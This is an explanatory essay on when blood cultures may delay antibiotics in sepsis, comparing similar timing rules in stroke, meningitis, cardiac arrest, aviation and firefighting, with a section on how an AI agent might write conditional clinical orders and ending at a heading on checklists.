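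A two-attempt limit on placing an intravenous line helps, but it needs a time limit as well. At a community hospital in Ocala, Florida, the protocol calls for ultrasound after a nurse has failed twice to place a line. In *Difficult Intravenous Access Requiring Ultrasound in the Emergency Department*, Huang, Winter and colleagues (2023) found that the 72 patients who reached that point got their line a median of 42.5 minutes later than the other 1,178. They suspect a shortage of trained staff was partly to blame. The patients were emergency admissions of all kinds, but a sepsis team could easily face the same delay.

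### The case minute by minute

Suppose an ambulance crew has already placed a working IV line in the man's left arm, the department keeps the antibiotic in its own cabinet, and two nurses are free. The antibiotic will then be ready at minute 8.

| Minute | Good veins | Difficult veins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The doctor orders the antibiotic and cultures together | The same |
| 1 | One nurse prepares the drug while the other looks for a vein in the right arm | The same |
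| 3 | The first set of bottles is full | The first attempt fails |
| 5 | The nurse is filling the second set | The second attempt fails, and the nurse calls for ultrasound and expects to finish at minute 20 |
| 6 | The cultures are finished | The doctor confirms that the antibiotic will not wait |
| 8 | The antibiotic goes in | The antibiotic goes in, and a colleague takes over the blood draw at once |
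| 20 | | The cultures are finished |
| 21 | | The doctor records the reason for the order |

With good veins, C is 6 and A is 8, so the added delay is zero and the cultures go first. With difficult veins, waiting for the cultures would add 12 minutes. At the rate Liu and colleagues found for septic shock in California, that delay would lower the man's chance of survival by about 0.36 percentage points. So he gets the antibiotic at minute 8, and his cultures come 12 minutes after the dose, when much of the yield probably remains.

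Some cases fall in between. If the nurse has filled one set of bottles by minute 8 but not the second, the antibiotic should go in and the second set can follow. If the nurse expects to finish at minute 9, the added delay is one minute and either order is defensible. The nurse may also be able to bring C forward by filling all the bottles from a single needle stick, instead of the traditional separate stick for each set. *Detection of relevant pathogens and contaminants in blood cultures* cites studies in which the single stick was at least as sensitive, but skin bacteria picked up in that stick might contaminate both sets.

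### Recovering the culture and recording the reason

Once the patient has received the antibiotic, staff can easily put off the blood culture. A culture order that stays open with no collection time is the sign that they have abandoned it. The doctor can prevent this by naming, before the antibiotic is given, the person who will draw the blood.

At least in some hospitals, staff still draw most of the blood cultures that were not taken before the antibiotic. Ryder and colleagues reviewed cases at two Nebraska hospitals that had failed the American quality measure for sepsis because of blood cultures. Of the 77 such failures before a national shortage of culture bottles in 2024, staff drew the culture within three hours after the antibiotic in 60, took longer in 12, and drew none within a day in five. The share without a later culture was far lower than the 40% in the German data on 6,561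 patients. A team that knows its own figure can judge how much it risks by postponing a culture. During the shortage, 11 of 30 failures had no culture. Staff probably skipped some of those deliberately, but in at least one case without a culture, a doctor had ordered it and nobody had drawn it.

A missed blood culture is still worth taking hours later. *The Japanese Clinical Practice Guidelines for Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock* advise drawing blood before any new antimicrobial, even if the patient is already receiving another one. Staff can therefore take the missed culture before a planned change of drug.

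The last step is to write down why the culture came second. The New York State Department of Health's *Adult Data Dictionary for Severe Sepsis or Septic Shock* (2019) allowed hospitals to report an acceptable delay if a physician, advanced practice nurse or physician assistant had documented a reason showing that waiting would harm the patient. One sample note describes a deteriorating patient, antibiotics starting now and the laboratory on its way to collect cultures. Difficult veins were not on the list of acceptable reasons, so "hard to get blood" would probably not have been enough. A useful note for the man would be: "Septic shock, antibiotic ready at minute 8, cultures not expected before minute 20, unsafe to wait, ultrasound draw under way." The times would also help the next doctor interpret a negative culture.

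### What changes for an AI agent

An AI agent can follow the same steps, but it may not know how many staff are free, whether the patient has an intravenous line in place or how long the pharmacy takes. Typical figures are a poor substitute for this information. *Impact of intravenous push antibiotics on sepsis management* (Hoang-Nguyen, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes a veterans' hospital that began keeping antibiotic vials in cabinets in its emergency department, for nurses to prepare and inject over about five minutes. The median time from identifying sepsis to starting the antibiotic fell from 132 to 99 minutes. The cabinets had little space and needed frequent restocking, so the wait could change from one day to the next even within that hospital.

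The agent can ask for the missing facts, state an assumption, or give a conditional order, which tells staff what to do in each situation they might find. To compare how much delay each causes, suppose the antibiotic is ready eight minutes after the order, the cultures take either six or 20 minutes, and a busy nurse needs three minutes to answer a question.

| What the agent does | Antibiotic given, good veins | Antibiotic given, difficult veins |
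|---|---|---|
| Asks, and orders nothing until the answer comes | Minute 11 | Minute 11 |
| Orders both steps at once, and asks in the meantime | Minute 8 | Minute 8 |
| Assumes good veins, and orders cultures first | Minute 8 | Minute 20 |
| Assumes difficult veins, and orders the antibiotic first | Minute 8, with cultures needlessly late | Minute 8 |
| Gives a conditional order | Minute 8 | Minute 8 |

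A question causes a delay only if the agent holds back its orders while it waits for the answer. The agent should also ask only questions whose answers would change what happens next. It should ask whether the man has a working line, because without one he can't get the antibiotic at minute 8. It doesn't need to ask exactly when the pharmacy will deliver the drug if the plan is to give it on arrival.

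The harm from a wrong assumption depends on the direction of the error and on whether anyone reads the assumption in time to correct it. Wrongly assuming the man has good veins delays his antibiotic by 12 minutes, while wrongly assuming he has difficult veins only makes his cultures a little late. An agent that has to guess about a patient in shock should therefore assume that the blood draw will be slow.

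A good conditional order for the man would be: "Send for the antibiotic and start the cultures now. Give the antibiotic as soon as it is ready. If the cultures are not finished by then, finish them right after the dose." The agent can write this without knowing C or A, and the nurse can easily see whether the cultures are finished when the antibiotic is ready. An order to give the antibiotic first "if cultures would cause undue delay" is also conditional, but it leaves the nurse to decide how much delay is undue.

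In a stable patient, the order must include a time limit: "If you expect to finish the cultures within ten minutes of the drug's arrival, finish them first. Otherwise give the drug at once." This relies on the nurse's estimate, which is probably better than the agent's. The order also needs a fallback, such as an instruction to call the doctor if the antibiotic has not been given by minute 15. But each extra branch takes time to read, and a nurse with a patient in shock may not read them all.

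The agent can combine these approaches by sending the conditional order first and then asking about the line. Its note in the record should separate what staff told it from what it assumed. Otherwise a doctor reading the note later may mistake the agent's guess about the man's veins for a nurse's observation.

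## Similar clauses in stroke, meningitis, cardiac arrest, aviation and firefighting

The sepsis clause largely leaves the people at the bedside to decide how much delay is acceptable. Protocols for other emergencies settle more of this in advance, in five ways: they list the few checks that must come first, drop a check that takes too long, set a maximum delay, have people do the check and the urgent action at the same time, or name someone to decide. Many protocols combine several of these methods, and all five can fail.

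### A short list of mandatory checks

Most strokes happen when a clot blocks an artery in the brain. A thrombolytic, a drug that dissolves clots, can restore blood flow if doctors give it soon enough, usually within 4.5 hours of the first symptoms. But some strokes are bleeds, which the drug would make worse. A brain scan tells the two apart, so unlike a blood culture in sepsis, it determines whether the patient should get the urgent treatment at all.

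Prabhakaran (2026), in *2026 Guideline for the Early Management of Patients With Acute Ischemic Stroke*, the current American guideline, sorts the usual tests by whether they may hold up the drug:

| Test | What it can show | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Brain scan | Bleeding in the brain | Before the drug, as fast as possible (for example, within 25 minutes) |
| Blood glucose | Very low or very high blood sugar, which can mimic a stroke | Before the drug |
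| Blood count and clotting tests | A raised risk of bleeding | No need to wait, unless there is reason to suspect an abnormal result |
| Electrocardiogram (ECG) | An abnormal heart rhythm or a strained heart | Recommended, but should not delay the drug |
| Troponin, a blood test | Heart damage | Recommended, but should not delay the drug |
| MRI for microbleeds | Tiny old bleeds, which raise the risk of a new one | Treat without it |

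A glucose test is on the mandatory list because it needs only a drop of blood and the result can change the decision. A patient whose blood sugar has dropped below 50 mg/dL may recover once it returns to normal, and then needs no thrombolytic. An ECG is also quick, but it mainly helps doctors find the cause of the stroke and judge the patient's prognosis, which they can do after giving the thrombolytic.

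Whether to wait for clotting tests is harder to decide. An abnormal result could rule out the drug, but it is unlikely in someone with no history of bleeding problems. Prabhakaran considers it reasonable not to wait if there is "no reason to suspect an abnormal result". That works well when a relative can list the patient's medicines. But if the patient cannot speak and came in alone, staff may have no reason for suspicion only because they don't know the patient takes a blood thinner.

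The guideline recommends treating patients without first using an MRI to look for microbleeds. Having more than ten microbleeds may make the drug considerably more dangerous, but only 0.6% to 2.7% of patients have that many. An exception in the explanatory text allows the MRI if it delays treatment by ten minutes at most, but the text describes this as "not plausible in routine clinical practice".

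A short list shows staff what can wait. A nurse with a scan and a glucose reading doesn't have to wonder whether to wait for the missing ECG. Doctors working this fast will sometimes treat a migraine or a seizure as a stroke, but the risk seems small, since the drug causes bleeding in the brain in only about 0.5% of such patients. The list is hard to keep short because each extra check seems minor by itself, and the people who add it are rarely there when someone has to rush through the whole list.

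### When the list outlasts the emergency

On September 2, 1998, the pilots of Swissair Flight 111 noticed an unusual smell in the cockpit. About 21 minutes later the aircraft hit the sea off Nova Scotia, killing all 229 people on board. A fire had spread above the cockpit ceiling. Under the airline's checklist for smoke of unknown origin, pilots were to switch off groups of electrical systems in turn and wait to see whether the smoke thinned. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada estimated in its 2003 report that this took 20 to 30 minutes. Landing was the last step, for cases in which the smoke persisted.

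The pilots turned toward Halifax within minutes, before finishing the checklist, then turned away to dump fuel because the aircraft was too heavy for a normal landing. The investigators calculated that the fire would have made a safe landing at Halifax impossible even if the pilots had started down when they first noticed the smell. So the checklist probably didn't cause the 229 deaths. But it could easily have caused deaths in a slower fire, since a crew that followed it exactly might have spent half an hour looking for the source before deciding to land.

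While the investigation was still under way, the board recommended that crews who find smoke from an unknown source prepare to land quickly, and that manufacturers and airlines shorten their checklists to fit the time a fire allows. In 2005 the Flight Safety Foundation published a checklist template by a group of manufacturers, airlines and pilots' organizations. It opens with a reminder that the crew may have to divert. The pilots then put on oxygen masks if needed and take a few quick, easily reversed steps. Unless they can see the source and put it out quickly, they head for the nearest suitable airport and continue the checklist on the way. The template keeps the careful step of searching for the source, but the crew no longer has to finish it before landing.

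On January 15, 2009, geese struck US Airways Flight 1549, an Airbus A320, at about 2,800 feet, shortly after takeoff from LaGuardia Airport in New York. Both engines lost almost all thrust, and the crew had only about three and a half minutes before the captain landed on the Hudson River. All 155 people on board survived. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's 2010 report, the checklist for a failure of both engines had three parts and assumed that the aircraft was above 20,000 feet. The first officer got through most of the first part, which dealt with restarting engines that were too badly damaged to restart, and never reached the instructions for landing on water.

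The captain started the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail that generates electricity, well before the checklist called for it. The board concluded that this kept the flight controls in their normal mode, which includes protections against stalling, and improved the outcome. A protocol that forbade any departure from the printed order would have made the landing harder.

The board also had pilots fly the emergency in a simulator. Some made it back to LaGuardia when they turned immediately after the bird strike. In the one attempt that allowed 35 seconds to recognize the problem and choose a response, the pilot did not reach the runway. Deciding whether there is time for a careful step also takes time, and in this case about half a minute was enough to rule out returning to LaGuardia.

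The board recommended a separate checklist for losing both engines at low altitude. A crew at 30,000 feet has many minutes to try to restart the engines and should use that time, so cutting the original list to a few lines would have helped crews at low altitude but harmed those higher up. Having two lists solves that problem, though pilots then have to pick the right one under pressure. The sepsis guideline similarly sets separate deadlines of one hour and three hours, but it has only one clause on cultures.

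### Removing the test

Bacterial meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord, can kill within hours. Doctors identify the microbe with a lumbar puncture, which draws spinal fluid through a needle in the lower back. Like a blood culture, the test works best before the patient receives an antibiotic. Some doctors want a CT scan of the head first, because they fear that removing fluid could make the brain shift downward if it is swollen or contains a mass. If they insist on this order, the patient gets the antibiotic only after both the scan and the puncture.

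Current guidelines recommend a lumbar puncture without a prior scan for most patients. The World Health Organization's *WHO guidelines on meningitis diagnosis, treatment and care* (2025) place the puncture "preferably before" antimicrobials. They list six features that require a scan before the puncture, including seizures, a severely weakened immune system and a score below 10 on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness from 3 to 15. For patients with any of these features, staff take blood, give the antibiotic and then scan. If no scanner is available, they start treatment and postpone the puncture until the feature has resolved.

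*Meningitis (bacterial) and meningococcal disease*, the 2024 guideline from England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), sets almost the same order. Doctors do the lumbar puncture before giving the antibiotic unless the puncture is unsafe or would cause "a clinically significant delay". The guideline sets no time limit for that delay, but the antibiotic must start within an hour of arrival, so doctors have to do the puncture in what remains of that hour.

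The wording on blood samples is less consistent. One recommendation applies the condition about delay to both blood tests and lumbar puncture. Another, in the section on treatment, requires blood samples before antibiotics without any condition. If a doctor cannot find a vein, the first recommendation allows antibiotics at once, while the second requires the doctor to keep trying. The writers probably assumed that drawing blood never takes long, which is usually true.

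In practice, the hour has often passed before the lumbar puncture is done. *Clinical management of community-acquired meningitis in adults in the UK and Ireland* covers 1,471 adults treated at 64 hospitals in 2017. Only 0.5% (about seven people) had a lumbar puncture within an hour, and 26% within eight hours. The median time to the first antibiotic was 3.2 hours. Only a fifth had confirmed bacterial meningitis, so many of the others may never have looked like emergencies. Even so, at hospitals this slow, a doctor who followed both the one-hour deadline and the condition about delay would give the antibiotic before the lumbar puncture almost every time.

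Until 2009, Sweden's guideline called for a CT scan before lumbar puncture if the patient was confused or drowsy, as many people with meningitis are. The revised guideline dropped this requirement to speed up care. Glimåker, Johansson and colleagues (2015), in *Adult Bacterial Meningitis*, used the national registry to compare 394 patients treated between 2005 and 2009 with 318 treated between 2010 and 2012. In the later period, patients got adequate treatment 1.2 hours earlier. Mortality fell from 11.7% to 6.9%, and the share with lasting damage fell from 49% to 38%.

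The drop in mortality is probably too large for the guideline change to explain. Glimåker and colleagues estimate that each hour of delay raised mortality by 12.6% in relative terms. At that rate, treating patients 1.2 hours sooner would lower mortality by about 1.5 percentage points, roughly a third of the observed 4.8-point fall. Chance could account for some of the rest, because there were only about 46 deaths in the first period and 22 in the second. Treatment also changed. MDedge's *Revised guideline adult bacterial meningitis improves treatment outcome*, a summary for hospital doctors, notes that meropenem, a broad antibiotic, was often used in the later years.

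The registry also includes only patients with bacterial meningitis, so it leaves out the people most likely to be harmed by the change. For example, it has no record of patients whose confusion came from a brain tumor and who were harmed by a lumbar puncture without a scan. Such cases may well be rare, but a study of this registry could not detect them.

In Sweden, patients who had the lumbar puncture at once got treatment 1.6 hours earlier than those who had a CT scan first. In principle, doctors could save just as much time and keep the scan by giving the antibiotic before it. The CT-first patients may have differed in other ways, but the most likely explanation for the delay is that many doctors wanted spinal fluid before they committed to a diagnosis. Removing the scan speeds up treatment even when staff don't follow the instruction to treat first, which is a strong argument for removing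 it.

The Norwegian Medical Association also advises against routine CT before lumbar puncture. Its *Unngå rutinemessig å utføre CT før lumbalpunksjon* reserves CT for cases such as a suspected mass, an atypical illness or one that has lasted more than three days. It cites a later Swedish comparison in which patients whose doctors followed the Swedish rules died less often.

The same change could be riskier where brain lesions are common. *Computed Tomography of the Head Before Lumbar Puncture in Adults* reports on hospitals in places where many patients have HIV, which makes brain infections and tumors more likely. Of 163 scans done before a puncture, 40 (24.5%) showed a possible reason not to do the puncture, including five of the 27 scans done on patients who had no indication for one under local guidelines. But among patients with an indication, mortality was similar whether they had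 a CT before the puncture (41.7%) or not (41.0%). The comparison is too small to rule out a real benefit or harm. A hospital in such a region therefore has less reason than a Swedish one to drop the scan, though there is no proof that keeping it helps.

### A cap in numbers

In cardiac arrest the heart stops pumping, and rescuers press on the chest to keep some blood moving. Checking for a pulse first avoids giving compressions to someone who has only fainted. The American Heart Association's *Part 7* (2025), its resuscitation guideline chapter on adult basic life support, gives health professionals "no more than 10s" to check for a pulse in an unresponsive person who is not breathing normally. If they do not feel a definite pulse by then, they assume the heart has stopped and start compressions.

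This ten-second cap is better designed than the 45-minute limit in the old sepsis guideline. The clock starts at an obvious moment, when the fingers touch the neck, and the person doing the check can count the seconds. A rescuer who is still unsure after ten seconds treats the patient as having no pulse, with no further judgment needed. This default is safe because compressions rarely do serious harm to a person whose heart is beating, whereas leaving a stopped heart without them is fatal. Applying "if in doubt, treat" to the brain scan in stroke would be dangerous because giving a thrombolytic is riskier than giving compressions.

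The American Heart Association acknowledges that, even with a ten-second cap, professionals often take too long to check for a pulse and have trouble telling whether there is one. Its guideline keeps the check for professionals, who have some chance of doing it well, but tells members of the public to assume cardiac arrest if the person is unresponsive and not breathing normally.

Resuscitation Council UK's *Adult advanced life support guidelines* (2025) set an even shorter cap for intubation, the placing of a breathing tube in the windpipe. Rescuers should aim to interrupt compressions for less than five seconds, and only those with a high success rate should attempt it, which the guideline's experts define as over 95% within two attempts. The skill requirement matters at least as much as the cap, because it keeps a slow operator from starting, while the cap only stops them after the time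 has been used. In sepsis, the equivalent would be to send the nurse who is best at finding difficult veins.

When a patient with suspected sepsis is far from a hospital, the careful option is to wait for a full assessment by a hospital doctor, who may find a different illness. Prescott and colleagues, in the 2026 sepsis guideline, suggest giving antibiotics on the way if that assessment is more than 60 minutes away. A rescuer can count ten seconds, but an ambulance crew has to estimate this time by predicting the traffic and the wait at the hospital door. A patient expected to be assessed in 55 minutes may easily wait longer than one expected to be assessed in 65.

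The same sixty-minute limit also applies to very different patients. It looks long for a patient whose blood pressure is falling and perhaps too short for one who may only have the flu. If the crew carries no culture bottles, the hospital will draw the blood after the antibiotic is given, when cultures are less likely to detect the bacteria. For a patient in shock, that loss matters much less than an hour of treatment.

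NICE's ambulance rules don't specify a number of minutes or hours, and their priorities differ by disease. If doctors or paramedics strongly suspect bacterial meningitis, they give an antibiotic outside the hospital when a "clinically significant delay" in transfer is likely. For meningococcal disease, which can cause overwhelming sepsis, they give it as soon as possible unless that would delay the transfer. The crew can avoid this delay by giving the injection in the moving ambulance. In the hospital, the priority changes, and tests must not delay the antibiotic.

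### Doing both at once

Charging a defibrillator takes several seconds, and a team that stops compressions to wait for it leaves the patient without blood flow. Resuscitation Council UK tells rescuers to continue compressions while the defibrillator charges, pause for less than five seconds to deliver the shock, and resume immediately. A skilled operator may also use ultrasound to look for a treatable cause of the arrest, but the scan "must not cause additional or prolonged interruptions". In practice, the operator can scan only during compressions or in pauses the team needs anyway.

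Stroke teams can also get detailed scans of blood vessels and threatened brain tissue without delaying treatment. Prabhakaran describes hospitals that inject the thrombolytic while the patient is still in the scanner, after a plain CT has ruled out bleeding and before the detailed scans. Someone who is alone with a person in cardiac arrest can call for help on speakerphone and start compressions at nearly the same moment.

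Working in parallel is the best of the five solutions where it is possible, because nobody has to give up either step. But some steps cannot safely overlap. A rescuer pressing on the chest by hand during a shock could be hurt, so the team must pause, even if only briefly. A machine doing the compressions can continue through the shock. Parallel work also needs enough people. On Flight 1549, the captain flew the aircraft and talked to air traffic control while the first officer read the checklist, which left nobody to look up the steps for landing on water.

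Some checks also have to be finished before the urgent step can begin. A stroke team can save minutes by preparing the thrombolytic during the brain scan, but it cannot inject the drug until someone has looked at the images. The antibiotic for the man with the kidney infection does not depend on the blood culture in this way, because it is the right treatment whatever the culture later shows.

### A named decision-maker

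NICE requires a "senior clinical decision maker" to assess a patient with suspected meningitis and make sure the antibiotic starts within the hour, after the lumbar puncture if there is time. Ambulance or clinic staff must also tell the hospital that the patient will need this decision maker. The sepsis clause names nobody, so a nurse could still be looking for a vein while the doctor assumes the patient has already had the drug. That misunderstanding is less likely when one person is responsible for both steps.

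The disadvantage is that the decision has to wait for the senior doctor, who at three in the morning may be in an operating room or at home. A rule that only this doctor can put the antibiotic first would then add a third step to the queue, and the patient would be worse off than if the nurse had followed a simple time limit. A named decision-maker works best when that person is certain to be present, as a captain is in a cockpit.

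The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires at least two firefighters to enter a burning building together and at least two to stand by outside, ready to rescue them. Firefighters call this "two in, two out". Assembling the team makes entry safer but delays it. The requirement does not prevent firefighters from "performing emergency rescue activities before an entire team has assembled", according to a note in the rule. Someone at the scene has to decide when this exception applies.

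The exception has no time limit and depends on whether there is someone to save. Suppose a crew of three reaches a burning house four minutes before the next engine. If the whole family is accounted for on the lawn, the crew fights the fire from outside until help comes. If a child is at an upstairs window, two firefighters can go in at once. This seems right, since four minutes may decide whether the child lives, and saving a house doesn't justify risking a firefighter's life.

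The decision is difficult when nobody knows whether anyone is inside the house. A car in the driveway at midnight suggests that someone is home but doesn't prove it. Under joint guidance from the firefighters' union and the fire chiefs' association, the exception covers a known rescue but not a routine search. This narrow reading protects crews from officers who would call every fire a possible rescue, but it will sometimes leave a sleeping person inside for four more minutes. A broader reading would save some of those people but also lead to the deaths of some firefighters, and there is no obvious way to compare the two without knowing how often such houses are empty.

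To accommodate small crews, the rule also lets one of the two people outside have another job, such as commanding the whole operation, as long as leaving that job to attempt a rescue would not endanger anyone else. A commander who has to run into the building can no longer direct the others, so it is hard to see how this could work at a large fire, though it probably works at a small one with a single crew.

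### The same five solutions in sepsis

To compare the solutions, suppose the antibiotic is ready at minute 8 for two patients. One is a man in septic shock with difficult veins, so his cultures will take until minute 20. The other patient is stable, and the nurse will finish drawing the cultures at minute 11. Staff start drawing blood at minute 0, except under the rule that abolishes the test.

| Solution | How the clause might read | Man in shock | Stable patient |
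|---|---|---|---|
| Short list | "Check for allergies. Nothing else may delay the antibiotic." | Drug at 8, cultures at 20 | Drug at 8, cultures at 11 |
| No test | "Give the antibiotic without cultures." | Drug at 8, no cultures | Drug at 8, no cultures |
| Numeric cap | "Cultures first if they add ten minutes or less." | Drug at 8, cultures at 20 | Cultures and drug at 11 |
| Parallel work | "Start both now. Give the antibiotic when it is ready." | Drug at 8, cultures at 20 | Drug at 8, cultures at 11 |
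| Decision-maker | "The senior doctor decides." | Drug at 8 if the doctor is there | Either order |

Removing the test is the worst choice here because doctors cannot tell by looking at a patient which drug will kill the bacteria. It may have been a good choice for CT scans in Sweden, because doctors can judge from the symptoms whether a patient with meningitis is likely to have a mass in the brain.

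The cap gives a sensible result for both patients, partly by luck. If the nurse expected to finish the man's cultures at minute 17, he would have to wait nine extra minutes under the clause, almost twice the break-even delay of about five minutes in septic shock. A cap for sepsis would need at least two numbers, one for shock and one for stable patients, just as pilots need one checklist for high altitude and another for low.

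The short list and parallel work lead to the same times in the table, but only parallel work includes an instruction to start the cultures. If a clause only forbids delaying the antibiotic, staff on a busy ward could easily never take a culture. Parallel work is therefore the better default. The decision-maker is most useful when the patient is stable, because a doctor might then reasonably hold the drug for three minutes to get a cleaner sample. If no doctor is there, the nurse should give the antibiotic when it arrives.

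## How experts are trained to make the choice

Clinicians make this choice at the bedside without calculating a break-even delay. An experienced doctor who sees a confused man with a blood pressure of 84 over 50, and hears that the nurse has missed the vein twice, decides within seconds to give the antibiotic. Hospitals want newer staff to choose as well and almost as fast, and train them mainly with simulated emergencies. This training makes teams faster and less forgetful, but there is much less evidence that it teaches them when to reverse the order of two steps.

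### Recognizing the situation

In the 1980s the American psychologist Gary Klein interviewed fire commanders about difficult decisions they had made at real fires. He expected them to have compared at least two options, but they usually described considering only one.

Klein developed the recognition-primed decision model from this work. An expert matches the situation to a familiar pattern, which brings a usual response to mind. The expert then imagines carrying out that response with the people and equipment at hand. If it works in imagination, the expert acts. If it fails, the expert changes the plan or considers the next idea. The expert takes the first workable option, which may not be the best but is available in seconds.

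In the man's case, the doctor recognizes septic shock with difficult veins and first thinks of giving the drug now and taking the blood later. Imagining this, the doctor wonders whether the line in the man's left arm still works. If it has come out, the plan fails, and the doctor will probably think next of putting a needle into the bone.

The model describes people with long experience, but even they make mistakes when they match a situation to the wrong pattern. A doctor who mistakes the man's confusion for long-standing dementia may assume he is stable and let the nurse keep looking for a vein. Much of the evidence also comes from people's memories of their own decisions, and they may remember a messy choice as a simple one.

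The bigger problem with a qualified clause is the lack of feedback. In 2009 Klein and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for his work on errors of intuition, agreed that people develop reliable intuition only where events are fairly predictable and they can learn from the results. A nurse who expects a blood draw to take ten minutes soon finds out whether that was right, but a doctor who holds the antibiotic for 12 minutes almost never learns whether the delay mattered. At the California rate for septic shock, that delay would cause about one extra death in every 280 patients, far too few to notice among the many who die anyway. Staff can therefore learn from experience to estimate the added delay, but they have to get the limit from research or from their hospital's rules.

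### Errors and innovations in a trauma unit

Experts sometimes depart from a protocol on purpose. In *Deviations from protocol in a complex trauma environment* (2011), Kahol, Vankipuram and colleagues examined whether they do this better than trainees. Vankipuram's doctoral dissertation, *Understanding Adaptive Behaviors in Complex Clinical Environments* (2012), describes the study in more detail and extends it.

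One observer watched a trauma unit in Phoenix, Arizona, treat ten patients over three months. The clinicians included seven attending surgeons (the most senior), seven residents in their third or fourth year of training, and seven in their first or second. The observer and an experienced trauma doctor compared the teams' actions to Advanced Trauma Life Support, the standard sequence for assessing and treating injured patients. They called a deviation an error if it could harm the patient and an innovation if it could help. They classed the other deviations as reactive if a change in the patient had prompted them, or proactive if the team was preparing for a later need.

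Vankipuram's averages add up to 91 deviations: 24 errors, seven innovations, four proactive steps and 56 reactions. By this classification, an auditor who treated every deviation as a mistake would have been wrong about three times in four. Kahol and colleagues report that novices' deviations were mostly errors, while experts' were a mixture of errors and innovations, but Vankipuram writes that the attending surgeons made no errors. Given this conflict, it is safer to conclude only that experts made fewer errors.

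The observer later added 20 patients, for a total of 30 patients and 161 deviations. Attending surgeons made 44% of the innovations, senior residents 33%, nurses 15% and junior residents 7%. Junior residents made 64% of the errors. These figures are shares of a total, and the groups did different work, so a surgeon who steps in only when there is a problem has more opportunities to innovate than a junior resident doing the routine examination.

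For the larger study, Vankipuram changed the definitions of error and innovation because it is often impossible to trace a patient's outcome to one deviation. An error now meant breaking the prescribed order in a way that disrupted the work, compromising care, or causing someone to repeat a step. An innovation was something new that could benefit the patient or the team.

Two of the examples resemble decisions under a qualified clause. In both, a resident examined the patient before ordering urgent x-rays. One resident finished the detailed head-to-toe examination first, which delayed the chest and pelvic x-rays, and Vankipuram classed this as an error. The other looked at an injured leg first, which took less than 15 seconds and allowed the resident to order the leg x-ray along with the others. Vankipuram classed this as an innovation.

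To check the labels, two other raters used the observer's written notes to classify 38 deviations as erroneous, innovative, reactive or proactive. They mostly agreed, but not about a surgeon asking a nurse whether there was a tuberculosis protocol to follow. This was originally labeled proactive, but one rater called it innovative and the other called it reactive.

A more serious problem is that hindsight can change whether a deviation looks like an error. In HealthExec's *The human aspects of decision support*, Vimla Patel, a co-author of the Phoenix study, describes a patient with a week-old head injury, a wounded leg and a fever. A resident skipped the head x-ray that the guideline required and ordered blood cultures instead, which revealed an infection. If the cultures had been negative and the patient had turned out to have a skull fracture, the same choice would look like an error.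 The example also shows a trainee deviating well, although Patel says trainees' deviations were mostly errors.

Only 13% of the deviations came during preparation and the first survey, when the team looks for immediate threats to life, and none of those was an innovation. Experts seem to follow the short list of urgent checks closely and adapt the protocol afterward.

### Simulation, pauses and assigned roles

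In a full-team simulation, doctors and nurses treat a mannequin or an actor without interruption, and then discuss the case with an instructor. This debriefing is a good time to discuss a trade-off, because the instructor can ask why the team held the antibiotic and what they would have done if the pharmacy had been slower. But the team often has no time to treat the patient again in a different order.

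In *Virtual Reality Versus In-Person Simulation of Sepsis for Medical Students*, Medwell, Old and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned groups of final-year students at an English hospital to different sequences of virtual reality and in-person training, then assessed 32 of them on a simulated patient in septic shock. Students scored about the same whether they had trained in virtual reality or in person. Three of the five who had only the virtual reality session recognized that the patient needed critical care, compared with one of the seven who had only the in-person session. A different outcome for one or two students could have changed that result. Every student had some training before the assessment, so the trial cannot show how much either method helped.

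Crisis resource management teaches the teamwork needed in an emergency, including leadership, clear communication and calling for help early. Anesthesiologists adapted it from airline crew training around 1990. In one technique, called "10 seconds for 10 minutes", the leader stops the team for about ten seconds to agree on the main problem, the plan and who will do what, so that the next ten minutes go better. In a cardiac arrest, someone continues chest compressions during the pause.

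The numbers in the name are a slogan, but a rough calculation supports pausing in sepsis. If the man's team held his antibiotic until the nurse finished a difficult blood draw, they would delay it by 12 minutes, 72 times the length of the 10-second pause. If harm rises steadily with delay, the pause is worthwhile as long as it prevents such a wait in more than one patient in 72.

The leader can also use the pause to assign steps to run in parallel. The leader's duties in North Bristol NHS Trust's trauma manual, *The Emergency Department*, include confirming roles, making sure someone has started the clock and setting priorities among tests and treatments. *Institution of an emergency department "swarming" care model* describes a Utah hospital where the doctor, nurse and technician examined patients together and then discussed the plan. In such a discussion, the doctor can hear about the difficult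 veins before deciding what to order first.

Practicing roles can save time with real patients. The systematic review *Evaluating the impact of simulation on patient outcomes* (Zanin, Poletto and colleagues, 2026) describes a children's hospital that used simulations to decide who does what when connecting a child in cardiac arrest to a heart-lung machine. Staff connected patients significantly faster afterward, though the hospital also produced a checklist, which may explain some of the improvement.

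### Rapid-cycle practice

Elizabeth Hunt of Johns Hopkins University developed rapid-cycle deliberate practice, which gives trainees more chances to try again. The instructor stops the team at the first mistake, corrects it briefly and has them repeat the step. When they can do it properly, they move on to a harder one.

Hunt and her colleagues tested rapid cycle deliberate practice on pediatric residents treating a simulated cardiac arrest, in *Pediatric resident resuscitation skills improve after "rapid cycle deliberate practice" training* (2014). The median pause between stopping compressions and giving a shock was 84 seconds among 70 residents tested before the program and eight seconds among 51 tested after it began. The share of time without compressions fell from 74% to 34%. The study compared one period with another, so other changes in the residency could have contributed.

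A randomized trial in São Paulo gives a fairer comparison with ordinary debriefing. De Castro, Coriolano and colleagues (2022), in *Rapid-cycle deliberate practice versus after-event debriefing clinical simulation in cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, gave both groups 40 minutes of training in the morning and tested them in the afternoon:

| Median result on a mannequin | Debriefing, 4 teams | Rapid-cycle practice, 5 teams |
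|---|---|---|
| Share of the arrest with compressions | 64% | 80% |
| Time from confirming no pulse to first shock | 47 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Pause in compressions before a shock | 25 seconds | 6 seconds |

The advantage may not last or apply everywhere. Recording failures removed four other teams from the analysis, and nobody retested the doctors weeks later. *Rapid cycle deliberate practice versus postsimulation debriefing in pediatric cardiopulmonary resuscitation training*, another randomized trial, found no significant difference between the methods in how quickly residents performed critical tasks or how well they retained skills.

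Faster work can remove the need to choose. If practice cuts a nurse's blood draw from ten minutes to six, and the antibiotic is ready at minute eight, drawing cultures first no longer delays it. But this kind of practice usually drills one sequence. The objectives of a course for newborn emergencies, *Rapid Cycle Deliberate Practice*, include completing key steps "within defined times and in correct order". That suits a cardiac arrest, where the best order rarely changes. If an instructor drilled "cultures, then antibiotic" the same way, a nurse might keep looking for a vein long after the drug was ready.

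### Checklists and prompts

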